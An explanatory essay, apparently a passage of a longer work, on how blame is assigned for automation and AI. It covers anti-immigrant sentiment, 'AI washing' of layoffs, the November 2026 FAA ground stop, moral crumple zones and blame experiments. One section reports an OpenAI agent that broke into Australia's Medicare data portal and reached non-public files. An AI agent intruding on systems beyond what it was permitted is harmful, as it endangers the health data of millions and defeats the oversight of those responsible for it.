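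### Blaming foreigners for automation

American factories almost doubled their output between the late 1980s and 2018 while employing about 30% fewer people. Better technology was a large part of the reason, but candidates in the 2016 presidential election talked far more about imports and immigrants. In a national survey that year on the country's most important problem, only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

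The political scientist Nicole Wu used the same survey to test whether workers were blaming foreigners for a threat that came from machines. She matched about 2,650 workers' descriptions of their jobs to estimates of how likely computers were to take over each occupation. Workers in the more threatened jobs were more likely to want less immigration and to oppose free-trade agreements, even after she accounted for education, income, party and attitudes to other ethnic groups.

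Some of these workers could have had good reason to fear imports, so Wu looked separately at people whose work cannot be imported, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. The pattern was much the same. This is fair evidence that their opposition to trade was misplaced, but weaker evidence about immigration, because immigrants can compete for some of these jobs.

The estimates were also forecasts, which few workers seem to have shared. In another survey, two thirds of Americans expected machines to do much of today's work within fifty years, but four fifths expected their own job to survive. If workers felt no anxiety about automation, they could hardly have been misdirecting it. Perhaps they felt insecure for related reasons, such as stagnant pay in their line of work.

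*Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) cites research showing that Chinese imports also raised unemployment and lowered wages in the United States. People who blamed trade were exaggerating a real cause, so their blame was disproportionate more than false.

Wu suggests several reasons why foreigners got more of the blame. A politician can promise a wall or a tariff, but has no equally simple remedy for automation. A factory that gradually replaces its workers with machines doesn't make the news the way one that moves abroad does. People also like technology. In 2011 only 6.9% of Americans thought more emphasis on developing it would be a bad thing. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, likewise found little support among workers for slowing new technology, except among those already worried about it.

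In an experiment reported in *Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu 2023), participants read that technology was displacing workers. Republicans were then more likely to demand tighter limits on immigration, and Democrats were more likely to support higher tariffs. Both remained reluctant to restrict the technology. Since they had just read about its role, they seem to have shifted the blame rather than mistaken the cause. But they may have wanted to protect American jobs by whatever means seemed available, without necessarily blaming anyone.

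Psychologists have found a similar pattern. Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz report 12 studies with 31,581 participants in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*. In American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017, people who worried more about automation also had more negative views of immigrants. In the last study, participants decided which workers a company should lay off to cut costs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, they laid off a larger share of the immigrants when the company was automating than when it was merely restructuring. As in the Slovak punishment game, an outgroup suffered for something it had not done. However, participants may have assumed that immigrants held the jobs easiest to automate.

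### The evidence against

In three studies, Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that telling people about automation did not make them less hostile to foreigners, as it should have if they were blaming foreigners by mistake. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear*, people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was a much bigger risk to jobs. They also did not become more supportive of policies to prepare workers for new technology, as Zhang says in a summary quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). Zhang took this as a sign that hostility to outsiders may have causes other than economic anxiety.

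In August and September 2022, Ladreit ran an experiment with 2,977 participants. Everyone read a news story about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its workers. One version gave no reason, and the other said machines would replace them. On average, reading that machines would replace the workers did not change participants' views on immigration, tariffs, taxes on companies or help for the unemployed.

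Participants did not think losing a job to a machine was more unfair than losing one for no stated reason. The share who said companies are justified in replacing people with machines rose from 36% to about 40%. The story also made people more worried about American jobs in general, but not about their own.

### How both could be true

Averages may hide effects on particular groups. Suppose half the people in an experiment are Republicans and half are Democrats. If reading about automation raises Republicans' support for immigration limits by 6 percentage points and does not change Democrats' support, the average rises by only 3 points. With about 1,000 people in each experimental group, as in Ladreit's experiment, a difference must exceed about 4 points to stand out from chance, so the researcher would report no effect.

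The experiments also used different comparison groups. According to Ladreit, the comparison group in Wu's experiment read nothing about job losses, so any change could have come from either the news of layoffs or the mention of machines. In Ladreit's experiment, both groups read about layoffs. It is quite possible that layoffs make some people want protection from foreigners, and that naming machines as the cause adds nothing.

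People who had lost a job themselves may also react differently. Ladreit found that participants who said they had once lost work to robots or foreign competition were more likely than others to support limits on trade and immigration when the story gave no reason for the layoffs, but not when the story attributed them to machines. This is consistent with misattribution, and suggests that a correct explanation can help the people most affected, even if it makes no difference on average. But the result comes from a small part of the sample and needs repeating.

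The link between threatened jobs and hostility to foreigners may have taken years to form, as politicians and newspapers encouraged it. Reading one article is unlikely to undo that, so Zhang's results do not rule out the link.

### Surveys since the AI boom

All of this research describes opinion before 2023. Automation then mostly meant robots and ordinary software, and few people saw it as a threat to themselves. By June 2026, 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026).

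Newer surveys have asked about AI and work, but the main ones do not repeat Wu's test. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who had read no political message about AI, 66% expected it to reduce jobs and 64% wanted politicians to do something. The policies on offer ranged from a robot tax to a universal income, but did not include limits on immigration or trade.

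Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. About 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. The earlier debate had centred on factory workers, but in this survey white-collar workers felt more threatened.

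Jacobs did not measure views on immigration or trade either. The closest substitute is party preference, and people who expected AI to replace their job were no more likely than others to favour a right-wing or populist party. In Britain, those who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were more likely to agree that the system is rigged for the rich and powerful. That might mean blame is moving from foreigners to elites, but it may also be that people who already distrusted the system expect the worst from AI.

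*Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* reports similar findings. In 38 European countries, people who thought AI replaces more work than it creates were less satisfied with democracy, and experiments in Britain and the United States suggest that the belief itself lowers satisfaction. But Zhang's more recent work, with Anil Menon, again found that views on policy are hard to change. They gave people forecasts that AI able to transform the economy would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets.

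Some people may now be making the opposite mistake by blaming machines for jobs that were lost for other reasons. In an August 2026 poll of Americans aged 18 to 34, 27% believed that an employer had replaced them or someone they knew with AI. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) notes that, according to research, the true share of job losses due to AI is smaller. The two figures are not directly comparable, since dozens of people can know about one layoff, but employers' own statements may also have encouraged the belief.

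## AI as the stated reason for layoffs, 2023–2026

In the first eleven months of 2026, American employers gave AI as the reason for 142,393 planned job cuts, more than two and a half times as many as in the same months of 2025. Workers had earlier tended to blame foreigners for jobs that machines took, but now employers were blaming AI for job cuts, and some had reasons to do so whether or not it could do the work. Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for a decision, such as a layoff, that it made for other reasons.

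### What the layoff count records

The figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month it counts the job cuts employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. The figure is therefore the number of cuts that employers attribute to AI, which may differ from the number AI caused.

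It also includes plans that may take years to carry out. The consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030, according to the firm's report for November (Blumenfeld, 2026, in *Challenger Report*). The latest AI totals in the table are from *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN.

| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
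|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | about 55,000 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

AI's share rose partly because employers announced 41% fewer cuts overall in 2026 than the year before. The monthly figures vary too much to reflect what AI can do. They fell by 97% between May and October, while AI models kept improving, and then rose again. Whether a month looks alarming probably depends on a few large announcements. In November the companies citing AI included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology firms, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Employers blamed market and economic conditions more often than AI, citing them for a third of that month's cuts.

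*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which keeps its own tally, counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. Challenger's total through October was about 193,000. Both tallies depend on what companies say, so they could be too high because employers exaggerate AI's role. They could also be too low because employers often cut jobs without an announcement, for example by not hiring or not replacing people who leave, and neither tally counts those jobs.

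Job cuts attributed to AI in 2026 averaged about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of the 1.5 to 1.8 million job losses in the United States in a normal month.

### Why an employer might blame AI

Investors tend to like it when a company attributes layoffs to AI. A company that says AI has made it more efficient sounds better run than one that admits to weak sales or to having hired too many people. On 7 January 2026 the research firm Oxford Economics wrote that it suspected some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story". Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*, compares this to an older trick described by the management professor Peter Cappelli. Share prices used to rise when companies announced layoffs, so some companies announced layoffs they never carried out, until investors noticed.

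Cappelli advises people to read past the headline of a layoff announcement. Often the company has not yet tried using AI for the work and says only that it expects AI to cover it.

Blaming AI also hides management's mistakes. Martha Gimbel, head of the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, says chief executives would rather talk about a changing world than admit they handled tariffs, falling immigration and other economic troubles badly. Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, calls AI "a convenient scapegoat" for them.

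Other companies cut staff to pay for AI. In March 2026, Meta was reportedly planning to lay off up to 20% of its workforce while committing $600 billion to data centres and hiring AI researchers. The University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI. What's really going on?* (2026) argues that the layoffs would help fund Meta's bet on AI, and that AI was not yet doing the workers' jobs. Spending on AI would be a real cause of such layoffs, since the company might otherwise have kept the staff. But managers chose that spending, and they mislead people if they imply that software has taken over the work.

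A round of layoffs can have several causes. Suppose a company has 100 more employees than it needs because it hired too many during the pandemic, and AI now does the work of another 30. If the company dismisses all 130 and names AI as the reason, all 130 cuts may count as AI layoffs, although AI explains fewer than a quarter of them. An outsider who knows only the total and the press release cannot tell how many of the cuts were due to AI.

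AI washing, or blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes, deflects responsibility much as companies once did when they blamed wrong bills on "computer error". Blaming AI also impresses investors. Warnings from AI developers have made the excuse more believable. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs. David Stout, the head of another AI company, says many founders tell such stories because they are under pressure to justify enormous investments.

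Outsiders sometimes attribute layoffs to AI even when the employer doesn't. When Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts in January 2026, it said it wanted to reduce bureaucracy, but the University of Sydney article lists it among the companies that were laying people off because they relied more on AI.

### The doubts of early 2026

Oxford Economics reasoned that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per remaining worker should grow faster. In January it found that productivity growth had generally slowed instead. But in February the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity had grown by 2.7% in 2025, and he credited AI with part of the increase.

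Productivity growth can reveal only very large-scale replacement of workers by AI. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs. If AI had fully taken over the work of the 55,000 people whose layoffs employers attributed to it from early 2025 through the autumn, output per worker would have risen by about 0.03%, too little to detect. Slow productivity growth is evidence against mass replacement, but it cannot show that any particular employer was lying.

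The Yale Budget Lab did not find that Americans were changing occupations unusually fast or that people from jobs highly exposed to AI were staying unemployed for longer. Its report, which Rogelberg described on 2 February 2026, concluded that the labour market was largely stable. An update with data through March 2026 found the same.

Also in February, the National Bureau of Economic Research published a survey of thousands of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nearly 90% said that AI had not affected employment in the three years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This seems to conflict with the announcements, and executives have less reason to impress investors when they answer an economist's survey. But the survey and the announcements could both be true if a few large companies were replacing workers and almost all the others saw no effect.

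At a summit in India that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that there was "some AI washing" by companies that would have cut the jobs anyway, along with some real displacement, according to Fortune. He said he did not know the proportions. Altman had an interest in playing down the harm, since his company sells the technology that employers were blaming, but he expected the effect on jobs to become noticeable within a few years.

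The reassuring findings from the winter cannot rule out harm that began later in the year. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the record month for AI layoffs was May, and that in August Goldman Sachs found AI's drag on hiring "clearly visible", though only in a narrow set of industries and for some workers. The bank names marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

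### The young workers whom companies did not hire

The best-known evidence that AI has cost people work comes from payroll records. For Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the three economists followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with and divided them into five groups. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the others:

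89 / 110 = 0.81

Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The decline in young people's employment was also greatest in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them. The researchers identified these occupations from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Where people mostly used it as an aid, young people's employment had not generally fallen. A general drop in office hiring would not easily explain this difference.

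The gap arose because companies hired fewer young people, not because they laid more off. The rate at which young people left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in those with little exposure. The strongest evidence of harm therefore concerns people who were never hired, and neither count of layoffs includes them.

Reports from other countries contain similar evidence. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) sees signs of a slowdown in youth employment that could be linked to AI, although it says that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people were having more trouble getting hired in occupations exposed to AI, while people already in those occupations lost or left their jobs at about the same rate as other workers. But it traced the change back to 2019, before ChatGPT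 was released, so ChatGPT cannot have started it.

There is also some evidence of harm from layoffs. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors cite research that tentatively found higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs in California. In October 2026, Goldman Sachs reported that AI layoffs were hitting workers aged 35 and over hardest and that finding a job was taking about five weeks longer, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

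### Other explanations for the gap

The Stanford researchers warn that they have not shown AI to be the cause. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI (the top fifth) fell about 18 percentage points behind their employment in the least exposed fifth. After the researchers adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap shrank to 9 points and was only borderline significant. The cause may instead be a surplus of graduates, as Oxford Economics suggested in January. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books and lectures, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. A similar gap appears in jobs that do not require a degree.

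Occupations more and less exposed to AI had begun to diverge before ChatGPT's release, especially during the pandemic. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called AI a flawed explanation for the fall in young people's employment. The Stanford researchers reply that exposed occupations had returned to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. They concede that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's payroll records.

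Working from home is another possible explanation for the loss of junior jobs. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a May 2026 working paper, based on 243 million hires in four English-speaking countries, which argues that people may be wrong to blame AI. In the Stanford data, adjusting for how much people in each occupation work from home reduces the 18-point difference only to about 15 points.

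Some of the evidence against a large effect comes from Canada. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, written for Statistics Canada, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not a job was exposed to AI. They could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population changes or trade disputes with the United States. Some of their results reflected longer trends that began before AI tools were widely available. In the American payroll data, hiring rates have fallen since 2022 at every age and even in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was also reducing hiring.

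American unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month instead of adding the 90,000 economists had expected (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). This low rate is strong evidence against mass job losses from AI, but it is compatible with the gap among young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the Stanford sample, and a little over half of them worked in exposed occupations, so a 19% shortfall in that group comes to only about 1% of all jobs. Graduates who wanted to be programmers but work in cafés also count as employed.

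### How much of the blame fits

Employers deflect blame when they say AI has replaced workers but it is not doing those workers' jobs. Altman, Oxford Economics and DG Trésor all believe some employers do this, and the motive is plain. But a motive does not prove that a particular statement is false, and nobody has measured what share of the 208,000 layoffs on Goldman's list would have happened anyway. It would help to know whether a company later refilled the posts, perhaps under other titles or in countries with lower wages, and whether AI was already doing the work when the company announced the cuts.

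There is moderately good evidence that AI has reduced openings for young people in some occupations. The timing, the ages of those affected and the link with automated tasks all fit. But researchers cannot say how many of the missing jobs are due to AI, because its spread overlaps too much with the effects of education, the pandemic and a general slowdown in hiring. Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not doesn't solve this problem, because a firm that adopts AI may already have been growing or shrinking for other reasons.

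Even where AI does the work, employers decide whether to dismiss people, retrain them or let them produce more. AI developers are therefore not to blame for every lost job, but they are not cleared of all responsibility just because some employers use AI as an excuse. A company may dismiss two people on the same day, a customer-service worker who rightly says a chatbot took the job and a colleague whose job the company was going to cut anyway.

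## Who gets blamed when AI is involved, or thought to be involved, in an accident

On the afternoon of 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide. Three days earlier it had extended an AI planning tool called SMART to all 22 of its regional control centres, and people immediately suspected a connection. American officials spent the evening denying that AI had caused the halt.

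SMART combines 200 streams of data, such as weather, flight paths and staffing, to predict where air traffic will build up. A team near Washington studies the results and sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which relays them to the human controllers who still direct the aircraft. The system cost $875 million, according to ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026). The FAA says it helped reroute 180 flights in a trial around Washington.

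On 13 October, House Democrats had already asked Congress's auditors to examine SMART. The Democrats complained that controllers and other safety staff had had little say in its development, and worried that it could "hallucinate safety-critical information".

### What people could reasonably suspect, hour by hour

Radar and communications at the regional centres became unreliable at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. The FAA ordered the ground stop at 3:54, when roughly 3,500 flights were in the air. At 4:16 the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed "a communication issue", according to ABC News' *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026).

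A reporter then asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, about SMART. "We're looking at that," he replied. In *Entire US Airspace Shut Down Days After the FAA Rolled Out*, Tangermann (2026) asked whether the timing was a coincidence and warned that a hallucinating AI model could give a controller dangerous advice. Air Space Intelligence, which built SMART, quickly denied any link.

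At that point SMART was a reasonable suspect. This was only the third nationwide ground stop in 25 years, as Funk (2026), in *FAA leader to face Congress*, points out. That is about one every 3,040 days, so the chance that one would fall by accident within a given four-day period, such as 10 to 13 November, is

4 / 3,040 = 0.13%, or about 1 in 760

But the FAA's network changes constantly, and its contractor had already upgraded thousands of sites, so almost any failure will come within days of some change. The timing was even stronger evidence against a router that a technician had installed in Arkansas that same day. But the public had heard of SMART and not of the router, just as the people who burned phone masts in 2020 had heard of 5G.

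Bad advice from an AI model might send aircraft the wrong way, but it would not make radar data drop out. A more plausible theory was that a new system handling so much data had overloaded the network, and nothing officials had said by 4:16 ruled this out.

The FAA lifted the stop at 8:15 p.m. At a briefing soon afterwards, Duffy said that SMART had no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that controllers use to track aircraft. "There's no possible way SMART would have impacted what happened," he said (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). His claim that the systems were not connected was better evidence than a bare denial, because an engineer could check it. But Duffy had helped to launch SMART in September and admitted that he did not yet know what had gone wrong, so it was still sensible to want confirmation from someone else.

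By 8:58 p.m., CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop* (2026) was already citing sources who blamed an update to the network that connects the air traffic control system. On Saturday morning Duffy said that a contractor had been moving a remote site's telephone lines from copper to fibre. No new evidence appeared after that to suggest that SMART was the most likely cause.

The officials' conflicting explanations had not helped. Duffy blamed old technology, while Mullin told reporters the trouble seemed to come from new equipment. Raw Story's *'Wasn't supposed to tell the truth'* (2026) reported that Duffy had nudged Mullin, which set off talk of a cover-up. Both men were partly right, since a new router had overwhelmed older equipment. The following Monday, *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* (King, 2026) still described how quickly speculation had centred on the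 AI tools.

Microsoft faced the same suspicion that week after its email service and several other products failed on 12 November. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* reports that the company insisted AI was not the cause. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in Windows, exposed when maintenance, diverted traffic and peak hours in North America coincided. This account comes from a company that sells AI products, but it is specific enough for large customers to compare with what they saw.

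### Five explanations for one router

The FAA traced the ground stop to a flood of messages, about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which destabilised its older equipment. It suspected a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The network recovered once the contractor, L3Harris, blocked both. By then 17 of the 22 regional centres had had problems. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though not all because of the stop, according to Hanson (2026) in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*.

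Everyone involved then offered an explanation:

| Who | Explanation |
|---|---|
| The router's maker | The device worked as the installer had configured it |
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and the maker needs to change its software |
| Duffy | L3Harris made a configuration error and monitored the network badly, and the FAA must also monitor better |
| Bryan Bedford, head of the FAA | A technician pushed through an installation on a faulty line |
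| President Donald Trump | The air traffic control system is "ancient" |

Most of the people offering these explanations mainly blamed somebody else, but the explanations could all be true. An old network could be easy to overload, two routers could be incompatible, and an installer could make that worse. Duffy's emphasis on age also suited his funding request for the FAA, which he nearly doubled to $50 billion after the ground stop, but the equipment is in fact old.

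Bedford gave the most detailed account, to a House committee on 1 December. Technicians had first tried to install the El Dorado router on 21 October and failed. On 13 November the router again had trouble configuring itself because of an undetected fault in the main fibre line. The technician "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said, and messages flooded the network over a backup copper line. The Altoona Mirror's *FAA leader explains air disruption to Congress* (2026) adds that the technician did not know about the fault.

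The next day Duffy told senators that a router configuration error and inadequate monitoring had both contributed. Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* notes that this was what investigators had found so far. None of the explanations involves SMART.

The suspicion of SMART was therefore misplaced, though understandable in the first few hours. It did little damage because officials and engineers kept looking for the cause and found it.

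### The moral crumple zone

The technician in El Dorado may have made a mistake, but he did not design a network in which one router could disrupt 17 control centres. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a human operator in his position may take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

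One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light in the control room went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators then cut back the emergency cooling. A presidential commission concluded that their actions had turned an incident into a serious accident, but it also criticised their training, the written procedures and the confusing control room.

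Her other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot switched itself off, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The pilots made errors, but automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over suddenly, without reliable airspeed readings.

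In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone.

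The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

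Vasquez, unlike Robert Hubert, was not innocent. If she was scapegoated, it was because she alone faced criminal punishment for a death to which the company's choices had also contributed. Elish's idea of the "crumple zone" is most useful in cases like this, where the operator did something wrong but other people had made the mistake likely. It is less useful when an operator had full control and neglected to use it, and it can then become an excuse.

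Blame for the ground stop spread beyond the technician. Duffy criticised the contractor's monitoring, and Bedford said of the failure, "I take full responsibility for it." His position as head of a large public agency may have made that easier to say, because the admission did not expose him to a criminal charge.

### When an AI agent did break in

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that can carry out a series of actions by itself, hacked into Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Medicare manages health data for more than 27 million people, according to VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026). iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reports that the agent reached "public and non-public files" in a Medicare data portal.

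Australians learned of the hack only in September, when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described it in a speech at the United Nations. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he said nobody was believed at that stage to have lost personal information. The Nightly's *‘Science fiction’* (2026) reports that it was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, and that experts called for urgent regulation.

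*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese criticised OpenAI rather than its software, telling Sam Altman that he was disappointed by how slowly the company had disclosed the breach. Three other government systems may also have been compromised.

The question of who was responsible has several parts, and each needs its own evidence:

- The agent carried out the intrusion. Records of its actions could show what it did and whether it got past a barrier or found a file that someone had left exposed.
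- Whoever set the agent its task had to decide what it could reach and who would watch it. Its instructions and permissions would show how carefully they did so.
- OpenAI built the agent and had to tell Australia what had happened. Its own messages would show when its staff knew.
- The Australian government had to secure the portal and inform the public.

The Australian government is a victim of the Medicare breach and also a party to the dispute over who is to blame. Jha (2026), in *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?*, asks who is responsible for keeping government systems secure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages reveal delays in Canberra too. A government that was also slow to act has something to gain from talking about a foreign company's delays.

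Weak security in the systems that were broken into does not clear OpenAI, because a developer that releases an agent able to break into systems has to expect that some will be weak. Blaming OpenAI for the intrusion and the late warning is accountability to the extent that the evidence supports each charge. It would become scapegoating if officials also used that blame to hide their own delays.

### How people divide the blame in experiments

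Accidents like these differ in too many ways to show what makes people blame a machine. Experimenters therefore invent an accident and change one detail at a time.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants about a car that had killed a pedestrian. One driver drove the car, and a second could step in to correct a mistake. The researchers varied whether each driver was a human or a machine, and which made an error. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was human or not. When a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

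This experiment supports the idea of the moral crumple zone and closely resembles the Tempe crash. The researchers warn that juries may be too lenient towards the makers of faulty automated cars, and suggest that national safety laws would work better than leaving standards to the courts. But real jurors hear days of evidence and argue with one another, so a short written story can't show how a trial would end.

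People do not always blame an AI less than a human. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments, each with 200 participants, in which either a human or an AI program decided whether to release defendants on bail or advised on the decision. Participants blamed the AI and the human about equally, but they gave the human more of the kinds of responsibility that concern duties, such as having to do the job properly in future.

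The difference may arise because the car stories put a human and a machine in the same accident, where blaming one makes it easier to excuse the other. In the bail experiments, participants judged a single decision-maker.

### Seeing a mind in the machine

People also blame a machine more when it seems to have a mind. *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) describes an early experiment in which 40 students played a game with Robovie, a humanoid robot. The robot miscounted their score and refused them a $20 prize they had won. In interviews afterwards, 65% held Robovie at least somewhat morally accountable. They blamed it more than they would have blamed a vending machine, but less than a person.

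A small sample of students talking to one robot cannot show that its apparent mind was the reason they blamed it. Joo (2024) tested this more directly in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*. In the first of three studies, people who thought AI had a more human-like mind also blamed it more for wrongs modelled on real incidents. In later studies, Joo encouraged some participants to imagine the AI as a person, for instance by giving it a name, an age and a hobby, and they blamed it more than participants who thought of it as an ordinary machine.

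When Joo asked participants to divide the blame among everyone involved, more blame for the AI meant less for the company, but when they rated each party separately, the company got as much blame as before. Suppose people divide 100 points, giving 20 to the AI and 80 to the company. If a human name makes the AI seem guiltier and its share rises to 35, the company's share has to fall to 65, even if nobody has become more forgiving of the company. On separate scales from 1 to 7, the AI's rating could rise from 2 to 4 while the company's stayed at 6.

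Courts and the public can either divide a fixed amount of blame among the parties or judge each party separately. A jury dividing damages by percentage can increase one party's share only by reducing another's, while an angry newspaper reader can blame one party more without blaming the others less.

Human-like features can also reduce blame. In *The mind in the machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator and staged a crash that was another driver's fault. Participants whose self-driving car had a name and a human voice blamed it less than those whose car had the same abilities but no name or voice. The name and voice had made people trust the car more, and they seem to have given it the benefit of the doubt. Giving a product a personality may therefore help the company when the product is not at fault. When the product is at fault, its personality can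 draw blame to it, which also helps the company if people see blame as something to divide up.

### Whether blaming AI is useful

People who blame an AI system may simply be unable to see who was in charge, without thinking the program is wicked. One can argue that their blame therefore gives regulators useful information. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers of a machine that learns cannot fully predict what it will do, so there can be cases where nobody has enough control over it to be responsible in the traditional sense.

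John Danaher, a legal scholar, added in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that people will still want to punish someone. He warned that if no suitable culprit exists, they might scapegoat a person who does not deserve it. On this view, widespread blame of AI is a reason to decide who is responsible before the next accident.

The suspicion of SMART gives the argument some support. People were wrong about the ground stop, but they did know little about the system, which the FAA had extended to the whole country four weeks after members of Congress asked for an audit. A regulator who paid attention only to the mistake would miss their valid complaint about how little they knew.

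Blame is informative only if it follows the facts at least roughly. Friedrich Spee made the same point about confessions by accused witches under torture. If people suspect AI in every large computer failure, as they did twice in one week in November 2026, their suspicion is little evidence of what caused any particular failure. It may still be evidence of how much they trust the companies and agencies that use AI.

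A stronger objection is that blaming a system lets people escape responsibility. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), written after decades of "computer error" excuses, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum listed the computer as scapegoat among the obstacles to accountability. A program cannot pay compensation, lose its job or feel ashamed, so no person or company has to answer for whatever share of the blame stops at the program.

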